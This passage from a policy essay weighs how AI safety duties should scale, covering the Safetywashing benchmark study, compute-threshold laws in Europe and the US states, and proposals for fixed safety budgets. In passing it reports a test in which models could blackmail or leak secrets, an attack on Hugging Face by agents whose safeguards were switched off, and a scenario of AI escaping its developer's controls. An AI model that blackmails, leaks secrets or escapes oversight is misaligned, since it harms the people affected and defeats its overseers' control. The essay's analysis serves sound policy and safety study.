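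Another commenter argued that the alignment researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. This overlooks timing. If Christiano's team brought the method forward by a year, that gave safety researchers an extra year to study its failures and companies an extra year to sell it. Whether this was worthwhile depends on what each group did with the time, which neither side in the discussion measured.

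### A duty to avoid spillovers

Five months before ChatGPT's release, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety researchers have a duty to show that their work improves the balance between safety and general capability. They said the more cautious researchers should try to avoid general capability gains altogether.

Hendrycks and Mazeika claim only that capability has a mixed effect on safety, not that it is bad. A researcher who improves a safety score but also raises capability can't tell from the score whether the danger has fallen. As with Mythos Preview, wider use and greater power to do damage could outweigh the better behaviour.

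They therefore ask researchers to measure both effects. Someone who invents a way for an image-recognition system to notice unfamiliar pictures should report how much better it notices them and whether it also recognises ordinary ones better. RLHF is one of their examples of a predictable spillover. People prefer answers from smarter models, so training a model on those preferences tends to make it smarter. They suggest researchers could instead teach models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

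Hendrycks and Mazeika sometimes speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", which compares the effects of a piece of research, whereas a fixed-ratio duty compares budgets. A company could spend the required share on safety but choose only projects with large capability spillovers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found a related problem in an economic model of an AI company. In the model, committing early to a constant share of computing power for safety had little downside, even before anyone knew how well the safety research would work, unless that research also advanced capability.

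### The Safetywashing study

To follow Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice, researchers need safety tests that a model can't pass just by being more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the usual tests met this condition. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent test of their idea.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on 12 benchmarks, or standard tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on a common scale and combined them using the weights that made the models' totals differ as much as possible. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

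They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed:

Correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and n is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

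| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resisting tricks that people use to get round refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not relying on stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37% |
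| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, the benchmark most relevant to RLHF, therefore correlated more strongly with general capability than capability benchmarks usually do with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could use these for "safetywashing", which means training a bigger model and presenting its higher scores as progress on safety.

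The link to capability often depended on how researchers measured a property. One example is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated weather forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain on 100 days should see rain on about 70 of them. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards a model for getting more answers right. A calibration measure without that reward had a correlation of only 20%.

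Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability and try to keep that correlation low. They also recommended that developers not claim to have made a model safer unless its safety has improved by more than its extra capability would explain, and that researchers concentrate on problems that making models bigger won't solve by itself.

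This is good evidence about benchmarks but weaker evidence about research. The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show how a particular safety method changes a model. A researcher might teach a model to avoid misconceptions without making it better at mathematics, even though TruthfulQA and mathematics scores usually rise together. Testing the same model before and after that training would show whether this had happened. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could make such comparisons, but expect them to ignore any rule requiring it once a benchmark becomes popular.

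A high correlation isn't necessarily bad. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods because it knows more is still more truthful. But the same model probably knows more about making weapons, so its developer can't use the better TruthfulQA score to show that the model is less dangerous overall.

### What later studies found

The models in the 2024 study are long out of date. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of 56 benchmarks and 53 models, found that safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing often rank models differently. It also confirmed one of Ren and colleagues' warnings. A version of the BBQ test that scores accuracy is supposed to measure bias, but its rankings agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. This version is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model.

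*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation, and three abilities explained 77%. One of the three was strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. These results make a safety-capabilities ratio hard to calculate, because there is no single quantity of safety to compare with capability.

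Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. On R-Judge's main measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. A measure that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models.

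Another test put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but the correlation weakened to −0.16 in a larger group of models.

Ren and colleagues' general warning therefore holds up, but their individual correlations may not. They treated any correlation below 40% as low. If a funder used that cutoff to decide which projects counted as safety research, adding a dozen models to the comparison could disqualify a project.

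### The case for accepting spillovers

Some researchers object that they can't study the dangers of advanced models without making models more advanced. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to improve the models and then study them. Christiano's experience fits both views. He had expected methods in which models debate each other or divide up a problem to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but his estimate was too low by a factor of about a hundred. The research needed far more capable models, but safety researchers didn't have to build them themselves. They did need access, which is hard for anyone outside a large company to get.

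Christiano also argues that safety research usually adds little to capabilities compared with ordinary capability research, since safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up progress. This is probably true of most projects, but it is less reassuring if a few projects, possibly including RLHF, account for most of the effect. Christiano accepts that his general expectation can be wrong in particular cases.

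A capability gain from safety research can itself improve safety. A model that follows instructions better causes fewer accidents, although it is also more useful to a fraudster. The training can also make models worse in other ways. Ren and colleagues found that models trained for chat had 11.5% more calibration error, on average, than the same kind of models before that training. Users may therefore trust a friendlier model more even though its confidence is a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

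Similar arguments arise over whether to publish interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Supporters want other researchers to check the findings and use them to look for hidden aims in models. Opponents worry that the findings will also help people build more capable models. Suppose Alder discovers why its agent loses track of long tasks. Other developers could use the discovery to detect when an agent is confused, but Birch could use it to build an agent that works unsupervised for a month.

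Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, argues that outsiders discussing AI capabilities in public may well find something the experts missed, because some questions are so complex and have so many possible approaches. This is a reply to people who favour openness, who sometimes say that capability researchers will already have thought of anything a safety researcher might reveal. Cameron D. doesn't know what safety researchers should do about the problem. The argument seems at least as strong for interpretability, where researchers publish experimental results as well as speculation.

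Secrecy also has drawbacks. Anthropic's redactions, for example, meant that outsiders had to take METR's conclusions on trust. Alder could publish its method for detecting confused agents and share the explanation only with other companies' safety teams, but this would work only if those teams kept the explanation from their colleagues.

### Sorting research into two categories

Some people want to limit the computing power that companies spend on capability research, which requires deciding what counts as such research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies record every job they run, with details such as its owner, code and data. AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing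 power for capability research and 4% for other research, with most of the rest going to customers.

Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. By this definition, RLHF was capability work from the start. But they allow non-capability research to have "minimal" effects on capability, so an auditor would still have to decide how much is too much. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, and warn that a company could misclassify work without intending to deceive anyone. As a check, they suggest that the company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capability category. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

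Work can also change category after it is finished. Alder might write a test that catches agents cheating on programming tasks and use it to decide whether a model is safe to release, which is safety research. If Alder later uses the test in training to reward agents that solve the tasks honestly, the agents may become better programmers. An auditor who saw only the original work could not have known that the test would be used in training.

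In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary between safety and capability work is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that companies can't evade by redescribing their work. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but that would leave no protected room for safety research. They therefore exempt some activities and, in doubtful cases, would rather count harmless work as capability work than exempt real capability work.

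They also think it doesn't matter how the rules classify work that uses very little computing power. This makes sense if the aim is to limit computing power, but it would be a poor way to judge a researcher's responsibility. An experiment that uses little computing power can produce an idea that every developer then uses, on its own computers, to make its models more capable.

### Who answers for the result

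Hendrycks and Mazeika place the duty on the researcher, but a researcher often has no control over how others use the research. Suppose Erin, a university researcher, publishes a method that makes agents better at following complicated instructions. Birch, a developer, uses it to build an agent that can manage a hospital's computer network, and releases the agent without proper tests. The agent then shuts the network down.

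Birch owes the hospital as much care as if it had invented the method itself, because it decided what to test, whom to sell to and what the agent could do, and it took the profit. Erin's good intentions don't make the agent less dangerous, so a capability gain from safety research should add as much to a developer's duty as any other gain.

Erin doesn't share Birch's duty to test and monitor its agent, because she can do neither. But she controlled what she published, and she could foresee that companies would want a method that made their agents more useful. She should have measured the spillover, considered whether another method would improve safety as much with less of it, and described the failures she knew about. If the spillover looked large and the safety benefit small, she should have considered not publishing. Isolationism, which Douglas examined in biology, is the view that other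 people's use of a researcher's work is never her concern. It would excuse Erin from all these duties, but it is hard to defend when the use is so predictable.

What Erin owes also depends on how much difference her decision makes. If another group was about to publish the same method, withholding it would have achieved little. Birch can't use this excuse, because proper testing would have kept the hospital safe from Birch's agent no matter who published first.

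A company has both duties when it does the research and sells the product. Christiano left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT's release, but OpenAI controlled both the later work on RLHF and the decision to release a chatbot that used it. A company in that position shouldn't treat the research as fulfilling its duty to make the product safe. Alder may fairly count the work on its hospital agent as safety research, but if the same method lets it sell a more capable agent to banks, it still has to find out what that agent does in a bank.

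## Laws that set duties by computing power, capability or size

Legislators have to say in advance which developers owe more safety, in terms a company can apply to a model it hasn't built yet, whereas a court can decide after an accident how much care a developer owed. In Europe and America, most legislators have chosen a threshold based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

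### Counting operations

To train a language model, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through it and adjusts its weights a little at a time. Engineers estimate the arithmetic with a rule of thumb:

Operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

If Alder trains a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), it uses about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and far below the 10^26 in American laws. If the model had 500 billion weights and Alder trained it on 34 trillion tokens, it would exceed both thresholds.

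The higher figure, 10^26, comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. No model on the market had reached it then, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), and xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that level. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that most supporters of a Californian bill with the same number saw it as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4.

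The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer knows the number early. Alder can estimate it when drawing up the budget, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that test results are available only after development, and a model's effect on the public can be seen only after release. A law can't easily make Alder handle its training data carefully if Alder finds out a year later that the law applied.

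### Europe's presumption

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives all developers of general-purpose models some duties, such as keeping technical documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it (including with adversarial attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The number of operations used to train a model is evidence of systemic risk, but not conclusive.

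The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Third Way, an American think tank, explains that the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues list other factors the Commission may consider, including the model's test results and whether at least 10,000 businesses use it.

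Setting duties by comparison with the most advanced models creates a problem, because a model can fall behind its rivals without becoming any safer. Suppose Alder's model can help an amateur make a pathogen. When the model is new, it is among the most capable, and Alder owes the extra duties. Two years later, rivals have overtaken it, and Alder could argue that the model no longer qualifies, although it would help the amateur exactly as much as before.

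CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says "frontier AI" can mean either models that extend what AI can do or any model above a certain level of risk. Under the first meaning, regulators focus on a few new models that nobody has much experience with. But older models are then no longer scrutinised, even though nobody has checked that people have learned to defend against them.

The duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover starting in August 2026, and gave developers until August 2027 to make older models comply.

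### California's two attempts

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose carelessness led to such harm.

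Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to a large model even for basic tasks.

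A better measure of capability might have resolved Newsom's worry about small models. His objection about the settings where models are used is more fundamental, because it applies to any law based on what a model can do.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes very different duties. A developer above the threshold with revenue of at least $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. The law also requires developers to report serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026).

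SB 53 imposes no general duty of reasonable care and sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar shift from liability towards transparency in several state bills written after the veto of SB 1047.

A crude threshold is easier to defend when the duties it triggers are light. If a threshold of 10^26 operations covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer wastes some effort on documents. The mistake would burden the developer much more if the law required the strongest safeguards or a year's delay. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore recommends using compute as a first filter. Models that cross the threshold would undergo tests and a risk assessment, which would help determine the safeguards they need.

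SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the dilemma behind it, which is that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The law lets companies design their own precautions and gives officials some power to check them. This makes sense while companies know far more than the state does. But the law also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so a rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026 could be lawful.

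### New York and Illinois

Unlike California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act originally applied only to models that cost at least $100 million in computing. It also covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model at much lower cost. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. This made the law simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it no longer addresses distillation, one of the easiest ways to get a dangerous ability cheaply.

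The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which has the same threshold as California's law, on 6 July 2026. It requires an independent auditor to examine a developer's safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction did at the time, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026) compares the three states, all of which require transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The speed of change is a good reason not to write a particular filter or test into a statute, but a weaker reason to let developers choose the required level of safety, since a legislature could set that level and let companies decide how to reach it.

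### Drafts in Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws allow for one, letting developers meet certain state requirements by complying with equivalent federal standards.

The Great American AI Act, drafted by House members of both parties, uses the 10^26 threshold. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would stop states from regulating AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by December, when Newsweek published *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

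Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would raise a developer's duties in steps according to its size, not how dangerous its latest model is. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer would also need an outside auditor to confirm that it follows its own framework. For a "very large" developer, a licensed body would judge whether its safety practices are good enough.

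In September, three senators were negotiating a stricter bill. Its sponsors had published no text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what aides told Reuters. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

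Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft, which Politico obtained. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that independent evaluators would examine each developer and its models. If they found a danger that could cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure 50 or more people, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

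These figures describe how bad the harm could be, but a judge would also need to consider how likely it was. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of killing 40 people, and another has a one in ten million chance of killing 60. The first model's expected toll is 24 deaths and the second's is far less than one, but only the second reaches the threshold of 50. Hand's formula for reasonable care avoids this result because it multiplies the loss by its probability.

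A high bar for blocking a model is easier to justify than a high bar for testing one. If the government blocks a release by mistake, patients and businesses lose a useful product, and the developer may lose its lead. But a judge can consider only evidence that someone has collected, so the proposal depends heavily on its evaluators. Developers would be allowed to pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't affect their independence.

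### Capable models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used "considerably less". The figure includes the training that follows the first stage, according to a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user pointed out in a reply that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

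If Anthropic's other 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, they don't count as frontier models under California's SB 53, though Anthropic remains a frontier developer. Those models could then have advanced the state of the art without triggering the duties that the law attaches to each new frontier model.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He says that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs may miss some powerful models and that relying on it left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. He also says Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so it is unclear how he knows this about OpenAI's models. Anthropic had supported SB 53's threshold as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect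 Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

Even the European threshold of 10^25 operations may soon be too high. Anthropic's scaling policy gives an example in which better algorithms bring a threefold gain in efficiency in a normal year. At that rate, if Alder needs 10^26 operations to reach some level of ability today, it would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. A few weeks after that, it could build an equally capable model below the threshold.

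As costs fall, more and more ordinary models exceed any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the threshold instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, they expected about 15 models a year to qualify. Epoch AI, a research group, suggested that regulators would have to raise a fixed threshold over time or cope with a large number of models.

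AB 1, a bill introduced in California on 7 December, would instead lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 and add much stronger duties. Large developers would have to assess severe risks before using a model internally and before releasing it, and admit evaluators assigned by the state. California's emergency services office could order them to stop training, using or releasing a model. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, strongly supports the bill, though he expects some technical problems to be fixed. A companion bill, SB 27, would allow the state to limit the pace of development.

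Lowering the threshold is reasonable if missing a dangerous model is worse than examining a harmless one. The state can also reserve its emergency orders for models that look dangerous after examination. However, a lower threshold would give evaluators more models to examine, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that governments already have too few technical experts.

It will also be hard to agree on which operations to count. Suppose Alder uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the first stage of training and 1.5 × 10^25 in later stages, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25. It uses another 10^25 to run an older model that writes practice problems for the new one. The new model passes 10^26 only if those operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and about models that continue to learn after release. If two states answered these questions differently, a model could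 be a frontier model in only one of them.

### What each trigger misses

Four imaginary developers show how much it matters whether a law sets duties by computing power, capability or size. Alder's and Birch's models are equally dangerous, but Birch trained its model more efficiently. Elm is a startup that distilled Birch's model. Fir is an advertising company whose enormous model only makes videos.

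| | Alder | Birch | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Score on the pathogen test | 61 | 61 | 61 | 5 |
| Yearly revenue | $2 billion | $2 billion | $5 million | $50 billion |
| Main use | Hospitals | Its own research | Homework | Advertising |
| **Does the rule cover it?** | | | | |
| More than 10^26 operations | Yes | No | No | Yes |
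| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pathogen score of 60 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Revenue of $500 million or more | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Medical use | Yes | No | No | No |

The pathogen test is the only trigger that covers the three dangerous models and leaves out Fir's. This seems to favour measuring capability, but the table assumes that the test is accurate and that everyone runs it honestly. Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests that results near a threshold can stay ambiguous for months. A pathogen test would also miss a model whose only dangerous ability was hacking.

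A developer that runs its own test has a reason not to look very hard for the ability, as with Anthropic's old thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and non-compliance was widespread. An outside tester would help if given proper access to the model.

A law that combines triggers covers fewer models if it joins them with "and" than if it joins them with "or". SB 53's full duties apply only above both 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue, so a model that falls short on either is exempt from them. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes a similar pair, with $100 million of yearly spending in place of the revenue test. Requiring both spares small companies, but it leaves out Birch and Elm. The EU's approach is closer to "or", because the Commission can designate Elm's model for its abilities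 even though it took little computing to train.

Expected harm, which all these rules are meant to estimate, is hard to use as a trigger itself because it depends on the number of users, the safeguards and other people's reactions. A developer can't know most of these before training. Expected harm works better as a standard for decisions about a finished model, such as whether to block it.

### Safety as a matter of use

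Six months before the veto, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a fuller version of Newsom's objection about settings. They argued in an essay that AI safety is not a property of models, because whether an output is harmful depends on who asked for it, what they do with it and what protections are in place.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a dangerous link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harm comes from the linked web page, which isn't shown to the model. To reliably stop a chatbot from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. For instance, an email filter can block the link whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

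On this view, duties should depend on how a model is used rather than how capable it is. Alder's model might do no harm summarising novels but a great deal controlling drug pumps. The law should therefore put most duties on the hospital's use of the model, perhaps through existing rules on medical devices.

The argument is convincing for a chatbot that writes one email, but less so for an agent that chooses the victim, writes the email, builds the fake bank page and collects the passwords. The agent has most of the context the chatbot lacks, so its developer has a much better chance of training it to refuse. Some abilities also have few innocent uses. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous in nearly any setting where amateurs can use it.

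Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on use can burden developers as much as rules on models do, because customers who face high compliance costs buy less AI. Suppose 10,000 schools, shops and clinics use Alder's model. A law on use might require each of them to look for the same hidden flaw, which only Alder has the staff and access to find. Making Alder look once would be cheaper and more effective. A clinic would still have to decide whether the model should control its pumps.

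### Marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also want risk assessments to focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could do without it. If a textbook contains much of what a chatbot says about viruses, the chatbot's ability to say it doesn't show that it has made anyone less safe.

Suppose 1,000 amateurs try to make a pathogen each year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding using books and the internet. On average, one will succeed every ten years. If Alder's model raises the chance to 3 in 10,000, the average rises to three every ten years, and Alder's marginal risk is the two extra successes. A model that raised the chance only to 1.01 in 10,000 would add almost no risk, even if its answers sounded impressive.

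This is a fair correction to any rule that counts dangerous-sounding answers, but, as in virus research, the result depends on the baseline. If ten developers release models one after another, and each adds half a success per decade to what was possible the day before, together they raise the average from one success per decade to six, even though each can truthfully say that it added little.

A legislature could avoid this by fixing the baseline, as Anthropic did when it compared its models with the online resources of 2023. Alder would then have to count the whole increase since that year, including what earlier models had already caused. That seems harsh if dangerous models are already free to download, because Alder's safeguards would prevent little harm. A fixed baseline is therefore better for deciding which models need scrutiny, and the current baseline for deciding whether a particular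 safeguard is worth its cost.

### Harm before release

A more serious gap in rules on use is that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A law that covered only customers' uses would not have applied to those copies.

Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that context mattered here too. OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards, given it impossible tasks and relied on a sandbox that leaked, and the same model might have hurt nobody if OpenAI had chosen differently. But OpenAI made all those choices itself, so only a duty on the developer could have changed them.

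AB 1 would require developers to assess a model before using it internally, so it would cover unreleased research models. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are hardest to measure during training, when they are most likely to appear. A law that applies only once there is clear evidence of danger may therefore apply too late. They want regulation to help people find that evidence, so the duties have to begin before anyone has it.

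### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law should cover large AI developers as companies. The law might apply to developers that spend at least a set amount each year on AI research or computing. A developer's duties would cover everything it does, including models that took little computing to train and work that involves no single model. For example, a developer might have to protect newly discovered algorithms from theft, or watch for employees who sabotage its security systems.

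American law already bases some financial companies' duties on their size. Bommasani and colleagues mention that banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. An examiner can ask how such a bank manages its loans without first showing that one loan could bring down the economy.

The approach solves several problems with compute thresholds. Birch could not avoid the rules by training its models more efficiently, and nobody would have to decide whether practice problems count towards a model's compute total. The approach would also cover internal research. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that only five to ten American companies worked at the frontier, so a regulator could get to know each of them well.

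The main gap in laws that set duties by company size is that they can miss small developers such as Elm. Bommasani and colleagues caution against relying on the usual measures of size because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and they give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Anthropic and OpenAI had also been fairly small by headcount. The usual measures can also wrongly cover a huge retailer that is only trying out AI. Measuring a company's spending on AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would exclude the retailer but still miss Elm.

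Spending is a poor guide to how much care a company owes, because spending can fall while capability rises. A fixed-ratio duty has the same problem. Size is better suited to deciding which companies a regulator should watch closely. The safeguards should depend on what those companies' systems can do and where they run.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that company rules should replace all others. A legislature could keep a small duty for everyone else, such as running a short set of public tests before releasing a model for download. Elm could afford that, and Elm and the regulator would know from a score of 61 that the homework helper needed a closer look.

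## Proposals to hold capability back until safety catches up

Most of the laws in force by the end of 2026 let developers improve their models as fast as they like, as long as they document and report certain things. A more literal reading of "proportional" would require safety to keep up with capability at every step. A developer could try to do this by spending a set share of its resources on safety, or by slowing capability work whenever safety fell behind.

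### A fixed share for safety

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to set aside a fixed share of resources for safety. It set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the promised share.

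Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk as the company grew, because the 20% applied only to its 2023 computing power. Suppose Alder promises 20% of its chips on the same terms when it has 50,000, and three years later it has 500,000. The 10,000 chips it promised are then 2% of its total.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), 25 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, so a third would have been a large increase. The one-third figure reflects a judgement about priorities rather than an estimate of what it would cost to make AI safe.

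### The safety tax

Some people who study AI risk call the effort needed to keep a technology safe a "safety tax". Devoting a fixed share of effort to safety would match the risk only if this tax stayed the same as AI became more capable, and it probably won't.

Systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause a global catastrophe. One that escaped its developer would need a great deal of computing power to compete with a leading AI company, and would struggle to hide such a large operation. The safety tax may be highest for systems somewhat more capable than people, which might get past their developers' controls before anyone has much experience controlling them. It may fall once researchers have found reliable methods, though a new kind of system could make those methods obsolete.

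Suppose Alder needs to spend 5% of its resources on safety in the first of these periods, 40% in the second and 15% in the third. A fixed share of 20% would be four times what Alder needs in the first period and half of what it needs in the second, when the danger is greatest. Some of the early research would still be useful later, but Alder can't do the later monitoring in advance.

AI can also change how much work a given share of resources produces. Developers increasingly use AI to do research, and capability research may be easier to automate than safety research because its success is easier to measure. Testing whether a program runs faster is much easier than scoring whether a model would behave well when nobody is watching.

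Suppose Alder spends 80% of its research budget on capability and 20% on safety. AI then triples the amount of capability research each dollar buys but doesn't help with safety. Alder still spends 20% of its budget on safety, but safety now makes up only a thirteenth of the research it produces. To get back to a fifth, Alder would have to spend about 43% of its budget on safety. If AI automated safety research first, Alder could spend less.

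A fixed share can still be useful as a minimum, since it is harder to cut quietly than a vague promise. But a developer that meets it may be spending far too little on safety, and can't easily tell from its accounts.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei wants developers to adjust their speed as well as their spending. In his September essay, he gives two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI to build more capable AI. He says recursive self-improvement is the main reason progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

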